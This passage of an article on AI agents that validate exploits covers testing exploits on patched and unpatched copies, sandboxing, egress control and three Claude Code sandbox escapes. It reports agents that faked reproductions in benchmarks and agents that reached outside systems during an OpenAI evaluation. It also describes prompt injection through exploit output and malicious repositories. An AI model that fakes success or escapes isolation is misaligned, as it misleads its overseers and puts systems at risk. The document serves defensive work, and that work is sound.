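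*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025) tested three agents, some general-purpose and some built for security, with three models on 80 web vulnerabilities. Depending on the agent and model, the exploits ran without errors in 25% to 70% of cases but triggered the flaw in only 8.8% to 21.3%. Even the combination with the highest rates on both measures produced far more exploits that ran without effect than exploits that worked.

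Many web flaws are reachable only after logging in or when the application has a database behind it, and the agents often failed to log in or set up the database. When they had incomplete login information, their performance fell by more than a third. A validation agent that lacks a password can therefore see an exploit fail against a vulnerable server, just as it would against a patched one. Given only the source code and the description, the best combination reproduced 22.5% of the vulnerabilities in up to three tries.

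*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is more careful when an exploit produces no visible result. The system receives the application's source code, the suspected type of flaw and its approximate location, but no public exploit. With GPT-4o, it exploited 12 of the 40 web vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench (30%), compared with 10% when it had only the running application. A separate program decided whether each attack had worked by looking for effects such as a new file, a changed database or unauthorized access to data.

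Sajadi and colleagues examined 25 of the failed runs. In 15, AXE had misinterpreted what the flaw allowed, and in two of these it reported too early that the flaw was not exploitable. In another run, it sent malformed requests, received no confirmation, and took this as a sign that the application was protected. They therefore treat a failed run as unconfirmed and leave the report for a person to review.

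These four studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to what an agent can do now. But agents have continued to fake success. *ReproBench*, published in September 2026, gave agents only a CVE number and asked them to do everything else. In 45.3% of runs, the agent simulated the vulnerability instead of reproducing the real one, and every agent did this in some runs. Only 5.3% of CVE-model pairs ended in a genuine reproduction.

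That is far below CVE-GENIE's 51%, although the models are newer. The gap is probably partly because CVE-GENIE collects the source code and advisories for its agents and uses critics to reject imitations. CVE-GENIE's figure also depends mostly on its own verifiers and critics, while *ReproBench* was designed to require evidence from the agents. A company should be wary of any success rate based on an agent's own reports.

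### Testing on a vulnerable copy and a patched copy

A better test is to run the exploit on two copies of the software before using it on the target. The copies are identical except that one has the fix for the flaw. If the exploit works only on the unfixed copy, it probably depends on that flaw.

Researchers already score agents by testing their exploits on patched software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts an exploit as successful only if it crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. Some of the agents' exploits crashed both versions, because they triggered a different flaw or the patch was incomplete. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) also uses a patched copy to separate exploits that reproduce a CVE from those that merely run and print a success message.

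The test also needs a sign of success that the exploit can't fake. For a flaw that lets an attacker run commands, the operator can put a file containing a random value on each copy and require the exploit to return that value. Each copy needs a different value so that a script can't save one and reuse it later. The expected values must not be stored on the test machine, and a separate program should compare them with what the exploit returns.

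Suppose an online shop asks an agent whether its Next.js server is vulnerable to React2Shell. The agent sets up two ordinary Next.js sites, one running an affected version and one running a fixed version, and finds several exploits that have passed a malware review.

| Vulnerable copy | Patched copy | Likely explanation | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value returned | No value | The exploit works and depends on React2Shell | Tests the shop's server |
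| No value | No value | The exploit is broken, or the vulnerable copy is wrong | Checks the copy, then tries another exploit |
| Value returned | Value returned | The exploit uses another weakness, or both copies are vulnerable | Checks both copies before using the exploit |
| No value | Value returned | Somebody has mixed up the copies, or one is misconfigured | Rebuilds both copies |

The first exploit is one of the invalid ones from December 3. It fails on both copies because neither exposes the dangerous functions it needs. If the agent had run it on the shop's server straight away, the agent could have reported a vulnerable server as safe.

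If the agent had instead used a demonstration site from the exploit's author, with those functions exposed, the exploit would have worked on both copies, because React's fix does not remove functions that a developer has chosen to expose. The exploit's success on the patched copy would have revealed the problem, but it is better to avoid it by building the copies from the official software.

The second exploit always prints "vulnerable". An agent that read only the output would see success on both copies, while one that checked for the random values would see failure on both. Either way, the agent would not use the exploit on the shop's server.

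The third exploit is genuine, but at first it returns the value from both the vulnerable copy and the supposedly patched one. The agent had taken the fixed version number from the Trend Micro page, which lists Next.js 15.1.3 as patched but also lists all 15.x versions as affected. After the agent finds the correct version in the Next.js developers' advisory and rebuilds the patched copy, the exploit works only on the vulnerable one. Testing only the vulnerable copy would not have revealed this mistake.

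If the patched and unpatched copies had been swapped by accident, the exploit would have appeared to work only on the patched one. The agent would then have needed to check the version of each copy rather than discard a working exploit.

Now the agent can test the shop's server, where the operator has placed another random value with the owner's permission. If the exploit returns the value, the server is exploitable. If it doesn't, the agent knows the exploit is sound but still has to find out why it failed. The server may be patched, or a web application firewall, which filters suspicious requests, may have blocked the attack. The hosting provider's own protection may also have blocked it.

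If the server's package records confirm that the fixed version is running, the agent can report that the server is not vulnerable. If an affected version is running, the agent should report that it could not confirm the flaw, and the shop should install the update, as Davidson advises anyone who can't be sure ("when in doubt: patch!"). A firewall may block one version of an exploit and miss another, and Trend Micro has seen many ways around such filters.

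If the server stops responding during the test, the agent should stop and tell the operator. Repeating the attack could do more damage, and the crash alone doesn't confirm the flaw.

### The limits of the two copies

The random value suits flaws that let an attacker read files or run commands, but other flaws need a different sign of success. For a memory flaw in the wolfSSL encryption library, Lotfi and colleagues' tests could not detect that a correct exploit had worked until they used AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports invalid memory access. An agent can use this tool on its own copies of the software, but a customer's server normally runs without it, so the same exploit might leave no visible trace there.

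Copies take effort to build. CVE-GENIE's $2.77 roughly indicates the cost of rebuilding the software and developing an exploit, but not the cost of adding a patched copy. Ready-made collections such as VulHub can save some of the work. *NICE* (2026) proposes reusable, machine-checkable recipes for building vulnerable environments, and had agents try to write them for 110 of CVE-GENIE's CVEs. Its method assumes that a public exploit exists and that the software runs on Linux.

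*FORGE* also saves effort, by writing a small program around the real vulnerable package instead of rebuilding the whole application. The exploit runs against the actual flawed code rather than an imitation, but a successful test shows only that the exploit works on the package. The customer's application may never pass an attacker's data to that code.

The agent may be unable to build a copy of a commercial product. Lotfi and colleagues left out products from companies such as Cisco and Microsoft because access to them is restricted, and CVE-GENIE's large test covered only software with public source code. Four of the seven known ChocoPoC repositories claimed to exploit commercial security products. A tester who needs to check one of these products quickly may have to either run an unproven exploit from GitHub or skip the exploit test.

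The malware review still has to come before the test on the copies, because a trojanized exploit with a working attack would pass that test. The vulnerable copy also needs to be isolated like any other machine that runs untrusted code.

### Writing an exploit instead of downloading one

The best argument for having an agent write its own exploit is that it doesn't have to run a stranger's script. Such an agent would not have started the fake LDAPNightmare program or the backdoors in MUT-1244's repositories, and it would have had no reason to install a package for colored text. The results suggest that this approach is practical for open-source software. Of the 428 vulnerabilities for which CVE-GENIE succeeded, 231 had no public exploit.

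The agent still needs good information about the flaw. CVE-GENIE reproduced 11 of the 15 easier CVEs when Ullah and colleagues removed the advisories and their exploits. It reproduced 10 when they kept the advisories but removed the code changes that fixed the flaws. With only the official descriptions, it reproduced 9 and took longer. So an agent can often do without an exploit if it can see the patch, but patches for commercial products are usually much harder to read.

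Some systems that write exploits still use public ones when they can. CVE-GENIE runs the exploit from an advisory if there is one, and the system by Lotfi and colleagues searches GitHub and other sites for code. An operator who wants to keep strangers' code off the test machine has to explicitly forbid the use of public exploits. AXE had no internet access while it worked, which brings it closer to that goal, but researchers had to give it the source code and the flaw's location.

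Descriptions from the web can mislead an agent too. A false advisory could give the wrong address to attack, as the broken Cisco exploits did, or list a malicious package as a requirement. Installing that package would infect the test machine even though the agent wrote the whole exploit itself. Rebuilding the software also means downloading it and its transitive dependencies, so those packages need the same checks as an exploit's dependencies.

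An agent's own exploit may also be wrong. In *ReproBench*, the agents themselves created the simulated vulnerabilities, and no dishonest author was involved. If the same model writes both the exploit and the test for success, both can contain the same misunderstanding. The operator should therefore take the test from another source, or at least have a different model or a person check it.

Even a correct exploit can damage a target. CVE-GENIE reproduced a flaw that lets anyone delete other users' data in lunary, a platform for AI applications. Its verifier created a dataset, had the exploit delete it without logging in, and checked that it was gone. This is a sound test on a copy of lunary, but on a customer's server the agent would have to create its own dataset and make sure it deleted nothing else. Even then, it would need the customer's permission.

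Some agents rewrite a public exploit as their own request, as Decepticon does for simple web flaws. The new version may copy an error from the original or introduce new ones, so it has to pass the test on both copies before the agent sends it to the target.

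## Isolating the machine that runs the exploit

A trojanized exploit can pass a code review and work correctly on the test copies. The amount of harm it causes then depends on what it can reach from the test machine.

### What the sandbox has to protect

The sandbox has to protect the agent's controlling process, which is the program that calls the language model and acts on its output. This program holds the model's API key and often a record of earlier tests, and malware that took it over could send commands as the agent. The sandbox also has to protect the operator's network and customer data, such as passwords and scan results. The target is harder to protect because the exploit has to reach it to work.

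gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, the disclosure policy of an open-source sandbox, ranks the ways a sandbox can fail. An escape, in which code inside the sandbox runs on the host machine, is the worst. Below it come reading the host's files, sending out data that the sandbox should have kept in, and getting into a neighboring sandbox. Crashing the host or other sandboxes ranks lower.

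An infostealer may succeed without any of these failures. gVisor's documentation warns that an attacker inside a sandbox still has whatever access the operator configured, and it recommends separate sandboxes for different customers.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how they protect the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs make requests to the kernel, called system calls, when they open a file or a network connection. A program that exploits a flaw in the host's kernel may take over the whole machine.

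Programs in a container use the host's kernel. Docker hides other processes from them, splits the powers of root into separate permissions, and grants only those on a list. Root in a container is therefore much weaker than root on the host. Docker can also map the container's root to an ordinary account on the host, but this option is off by default.

Malware can escape by exploiting a single flaw in the shared kernel that these restrictions don't block. Docker lists more than a dozen past kernel flaws that its default settings blocked, and argues that these settings probably block unknown flaws too. But it acknowledges that the default permissions and shared folders may not fully isolate a container, especially in combination with a kernel flaw.

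gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry handles the program's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own to the host. An attacker has to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code.

gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) applies this to an actual Linux kernel flaw. The exploit used the loopback interface, through which a machine sends network traffic to itself. In gVisor, that traffic never reaches the host. Even if the Sentry had contained the same flaw, the attacker would have taken over only the Sentry.

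A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on virtual hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. According to O'Reilly's *Docker security*, an attacker has to get through both the virtual machine's kernel and the hypervisor before reaching the host's kernel. If the exploit runs as root, it can usually control the virtual machine's kernel, which leaves the hypervisor as the main barrier.

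| Sandbox | What an escape requires | Main drawback for testing exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Container | A flaw in the host's kernel that the container can reach | An exploit for a kernel flaw attacks the host itself |
| gVisor | A flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel | Exploits that need unusual kernel features fail |
| Virtual machine | Usually a flaw in the hypervisor or its virtual devices | It needs more memory and takes longer to start |

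gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, although they offer an alternative. They also point out in gVisor's *Security Model* that hypervisors have had exploitable flaws and that the code for virtual devices can be complex. Attacks on the processor itself, such as Spectre, are a problem for all three types.

The choice of isolation can also affect the verdict, because gVisor doesn't support every Linux feature. A working exploit that needs a missing feature will fail, and an agent could wrongly report the target as safe. A virtual machine avoids most of these failures. It is also the right place to run a vulnerable copy of the target when the flaw is in the Linux kernel, since a container has no kernel of its own.

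A configuration mistake can defeat any of these sandboxes. Some agents start their own containers through Docker's control socket, a file that accepts commands for Docker. If the operator exposes the socket inside a gVisor sandbox, malware can use it to start a new container without gVisor's protection. gVisor's developers don't consider this a flaw, because a secure installation never exposes the socket. The controlling process should start the machines, and the exploit should have no way to request one.

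### One run in separate stages

Suppose a company asks an agent to check whether its Joomla website has a plugin flaw that lets anyone run commands on the server. The agent has a Python exploit that makes the server connect back to the tester. A reviewer has approved the exploit but missed malware in one of its packages.

The controlling process runs on its own machine and never executes the exploit. It sends the approved files to a preparation machine, which can contact only the operator's package mirror. Installing a package can run its code, so the preparation machine holds no passwords or information about the company. Malware that ran during installation would have little to steal and no outside server to send it to. The mirror has to refuse requests for unapproved packages, because if it fetched them from PyPI, the malware could download more code.

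Once the packages are in place, the operator's software saves the disk as an image and deletes the preparation machine. It then starts a new virtual machine, the test machine, from the image to run the exploit. UT Austin RSOC recommends disposable virtual machines with no access to production credentials, shared drives or the researcher's main browser profile. If an exploit needs a login, the company can create an account for the test and delete it afterward.

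The test machine can contact only the website and one callback address, where a listener waits for the website's server to connect back. The listener runs on a separate machine that the operator controls, accepts connections only from that server and the test machine, and forwards nothing to the internet. These rules have to be enforced outside the test machine, because malware with root access could change a firewall inside it. They also have to block the internal address from which many cloud providers hand out temporary keys.

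When the exploit runs, the server connects to the listener, which requests the random value stored there. The value matches, so the server is exploitable. The hidden malware also starts and tries to download a trojan, but the firewall blocks the connection. The agent receives the test result and a warning about the blocked connection.

The operator's software then saves the network log and destroys the machine, though after a warning like this one it should first copy the disk for an investigator. Destroying the machine prevents the malware from affecting the next test, but it doesn't undo changes to the website or recover data already sent out.

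Starting a new virtual machine for every exploit attempt is practical. The Morning Paper's *Firecracker* (2020) describes the small virtual machines behind Amazon's Lambda service, which start in about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the request to create one. A full Kali system would take longer. Firecracker also puts a second sandbox around the process that runs each virtual machine, which an attacker who breaks out of the virtual machine would still have to escape.

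Lambda saves time by reusing one virtual machine for many runs of the same function. A validation agent should instead use a new machine for every run, even when it repeats the same exploit, because a retry on the same machine could have activated ChocoPoC's trojan.

### Limiting what comes back

The exploit's output may contain a prompt injection, so the agent should receive as little of that output as possible. AI Now Institute also warns against passing an agent's output to an automated system that doesn't clean its input. For example, a company might have software that closes a repair ticket when the agent reports a server as safe.

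Output can also be too long for a model to read. Lotfi and colleagues' debugging logs reached about 480 megabytes, so they used text filters to pass on only errors, warnings, failed container builds and relevant code. Filtering shortens the logs but doesn't make them safe, since an attacker can write an instruction that looks like an error message.

In the Joomla test, the agent needs very little text. A separate program can report whether the random value matched, whether the script ended with an error, and which connections the firewall blocked. If the script fails, the agent may need the error message to repair it. A second model without tools could read the message and choose from a fixed list of causes, such as a missing package or a refused login. An attacker could still mislead that model, but could not use it to run a command. Any repair that adds code or a package must go back through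 review and the preparation machine.

A person should still be able to read the full log, since they may need it to check the verdict. They should open it as plain text on a machine without customer data.

### Why a list of bad addresses is not enough

Many networks allow outgoing connections unless the destination is on a list of known malicious addresses. Such a list would probably have missed ChocoPoC, which used the legitimate mapping service Mapbox. The fake LDAPNightmare exploit in Trend Micro's *Information Stealer Masquerades as LDAPNightmare PoC Exploit* downloaded one of its scripts from Pastebin, which many people use for ordinary text. A company can't easily block every service that lets strangers store files.

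Looking more closely at the traffic may not help. According to YesWeHack, ChocoPoC's encrypted connection had Mapbox's name and a valid Mapbox certificate because it went to Mapbox, and only the content of the dataset was malicious.

Default denial blocks every destination that the operator hasn't approved. The operator doesn't have to know whether Mapbox or Pastebin is dangerous, only that a test of a Joomla website doesn't need them. Blocked connections are also useful evidence, because a machine used only to test one website doesn't need to contact data-hosting services. UT Austin RSOC recommends watching developers' workstations for unusual traffic to these services, but that traffic is harder to interpret because a developer may have a good reason to use them.

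The rule has to cover DNS lookups too. Malware can put stolen data into the names it looks up, and the requests may reach a name server the attacker controls. The operator can avoid this by giving the test machine the website's IP address in advance and turning off all other lookups.

A content delivery network, which passes visitors' requests on to a website, creates another gap. Thousands of unrelated sites may share its addresses, and the attacker could own one of those sites. If the company agrees, the agent can connect directly to the company's server. This also prevents the network's filters from blocking a genuine exploit.

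### Leaks through the target

A firewall that denies traffic by default must still let the exploit reach the target, and a working exploit may be able to run commands there. Malware on the test machine could send its data to the target server and make that server forward it to the attacker. The firewall would not block this because it allows traffic to the target.

The attacker may not need data from the test machine. Knowing that the server is vulnerable is valuable on its own, and a trojanized exploit could make the server report this to the attacker or install a backdoor. YesWeHack points out that checking an exploit against real configurations often means contacting systems on the internet. An agent that never contacted them couldn't learn how they are set up.

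The company can reduce this risk by temporarily blocking the server's outgoing connections, except to the listener and any services the website needs. This is easier for a small website than for a server that other systems depend on. The agent should also run the exploit first against a vulnerable copy with no internet access. If the copy tries to contact anything except the listener, the agent shouldn't use the exploit on the real server. A clean result is weaker evidence, because malware can detect where it is running and stay inactive until it reaches the real target.

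Some exploits need more complicated network rules. In the genuine LDAPNightmare attack (Yair and Morag, 2025, *LDAPNightmare*), the target looks up an outside domain and then contacts the tester's machine, which sends a malicious reply that crashes the target. The tester's machine therefore has to accept a connection from the target as well as start one.

The test machine doesn't need internet access for the lookup, which goes through the target's own DNS server. It only needs to reach the target on the local network, so the operator can block all its other traffic. The operator should also use its own domain for the lookup, because whoever runs the domain can see that somebody is testing and may be able to tell which network the request came from.

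### When a successful test breaks the target

LDAPNightmare is a denial-of-service flaw. The genuine exploit crashes the Windows process that handles logins and security rules, which forces the server to restart. Yair and Morag published it so that organizations could check whether their servers were protected. Patched servers did not crash in their tests, but the check would crash a vulnerable one.

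Testing an unpatched server could interrupt work for everyone who depends on it. The exploit works on Windows servers, including domain controllers, which manage logins for an organization's network. An agent that tested all of a company's domain controllers one after another could stop people from logging in anywhere on its network. Sandboxing the machine that runs the exploit would not prevent this, because the operator has deliberately allowed the traffic that causes the damage.

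The agent should attack a copy of the target when a successful exploit would crash it, delete data or make another change that is hard to reverse. It should also use a copy for memory flaws where a failed exploit could crash the target. For LDAPNightmare, the agent can test the exploit on a Windows server built with the same version and updates as the real one. It doesn't need the copy if reliable update records show that the real server is missing the December 2024 fix. The company should install the fix either way.

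The copy should not be a clone of the real domain controller, because a clone would contain the whole organization's login data. Yair and Morag used two newly installed domain controllers with their own test domains, one as the attacker and the other as the victim. They tested Windows Server 2019 and 2022 and expect the exploit to work on every unpatched version. To check whether it works on another version, an agent would need to build a copy running that version.

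A copy can also replace outside systems that the attack needs. To reproduce a flaw in *curl*, a program that downloads data, Lotfi and colleagues ran the vulnerable client in one container and the web server it contacted in another. Their experiments had no contact with external systems. The researchers excluded some flaws that required direct access to hardware, which their containers could not imitate.

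YesWeHack notes that isolated labs take effort to maintain, especially under time pressure. Testing the live server makes more sense when the exploit only reads a harmless value and the tester needs to know whether the server's settings or firewall stop the attack, which a copy may not show. Even then, the owner should agree to the test in advance and have someone ready to restore the service.

### Three escapes from Claude Code's sandbox

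In 2026, researchers found at least three ways to escape Claude Code's own sandbox. Each attack exploited the way Claude Code handled files or folders, and none of the published descriptions involves a flaw in the host's kernel.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), a February advisory, describes a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox, which didn't protect a settings file if the file was missing when Claude Code started. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and fill it with commands that would run outside the sandbox, with the user's privileges, the next time the user started Claude Code. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), the official record, listed no known exploitation when the flaw became public.

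The second flaw, published in April, involved symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, a program in the sandbox could create a link to a place outside the project folder, though it could not write there itself. When the part of Claude Code outside the sandbox later wrote to a path that included the link, it followed the link and changed a file outside the folder without asking the user. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.64.

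GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (July 2026) describes how an attacker could overwrite files in the user's home folder and run code outside the sandbox by making Claude Code misidentify the location of a project's Git data. To do this reliably, the attacker needed the user to download a malicious repository containing a prompt injection and run Claude Code on it, which is close to what a validation agent does every day. Versions from 2.1.38 up to, but not including, 2.1.163 were vulnerable.

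The staged design would have made all three harder to use. In each, code in the sandbox shared files with a more powerful program outside it, whereas the test machine shares no folders with the controlling process. A trojan could still create a settings file or a link on the test machine, but nothing outside would open it, and the machine would soon be discarded. The operator has to keep this separation when copying results out. For example, a program that unpacks an archive from the test machine could follow a malicious link inside it.

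In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated reached outside systems during an OpenAI evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research organization METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### How far to trust several layers

AI Now cites the first two Claude Code flaws as evidence that sandboxing is not a sufficient defense. It argues that an attacker who can run code can identify the sandbox and use a suitable flaw to escape. Anthropic had already fixed both flaws in every version of Claude Code that AI Now tested, but the third flaw supports AI Now's general point. GitLab published that flaw about two weeks after AI Now's article, and it affected the oldest version AI Now tested.

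Several layers can still make an attack much harder, provided that one flaw doesn't defeat them all. Docker's restrictions on a container mostly depend on the host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw may let an attacker bypass several at once. A virtual machine, a firewall on another machine and a short-lived test account are more independent. An attacker who escapes the virtual machine still has to get past the firewall, and the account may expire before anyone tries to use it.

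The operator should also plan for the exploit to escape its sandbox. Docker recommends that a server running its containers run little else. For a validation agent, this means a dedicated host with no customer records and no route to the office network. gVisor's developers warn that a sandbox can't replace a secure overall design, since malware may find a vulnerable service on the network without escaping.

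The published accounts of ChocoPoC, Webrat and MUT-1244 describe theft and remote control, not attempts to escape from a virtual machine. Attackers who publish a fake exploit for anyone to download may not want to risk exposing a valuable hypervisor flaw. But an attacker might take that risk if they knew that a particular security company runs every exploit automatically and has banks or governments among its customers.

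For ordinary business systems, the staged design is a reasonable answer to AI Now's objection because it doesn't depend on a perfect sandbox. The case for AI Now's advice is stronger for safety-critical systems, such as the controls of a power station. However well the test machine is isolated, a trojanized exploit could do serious damage to these systems through the one connection the operator has to allow. An agent should test a copy of such a system, on a network with no connection to the real one.
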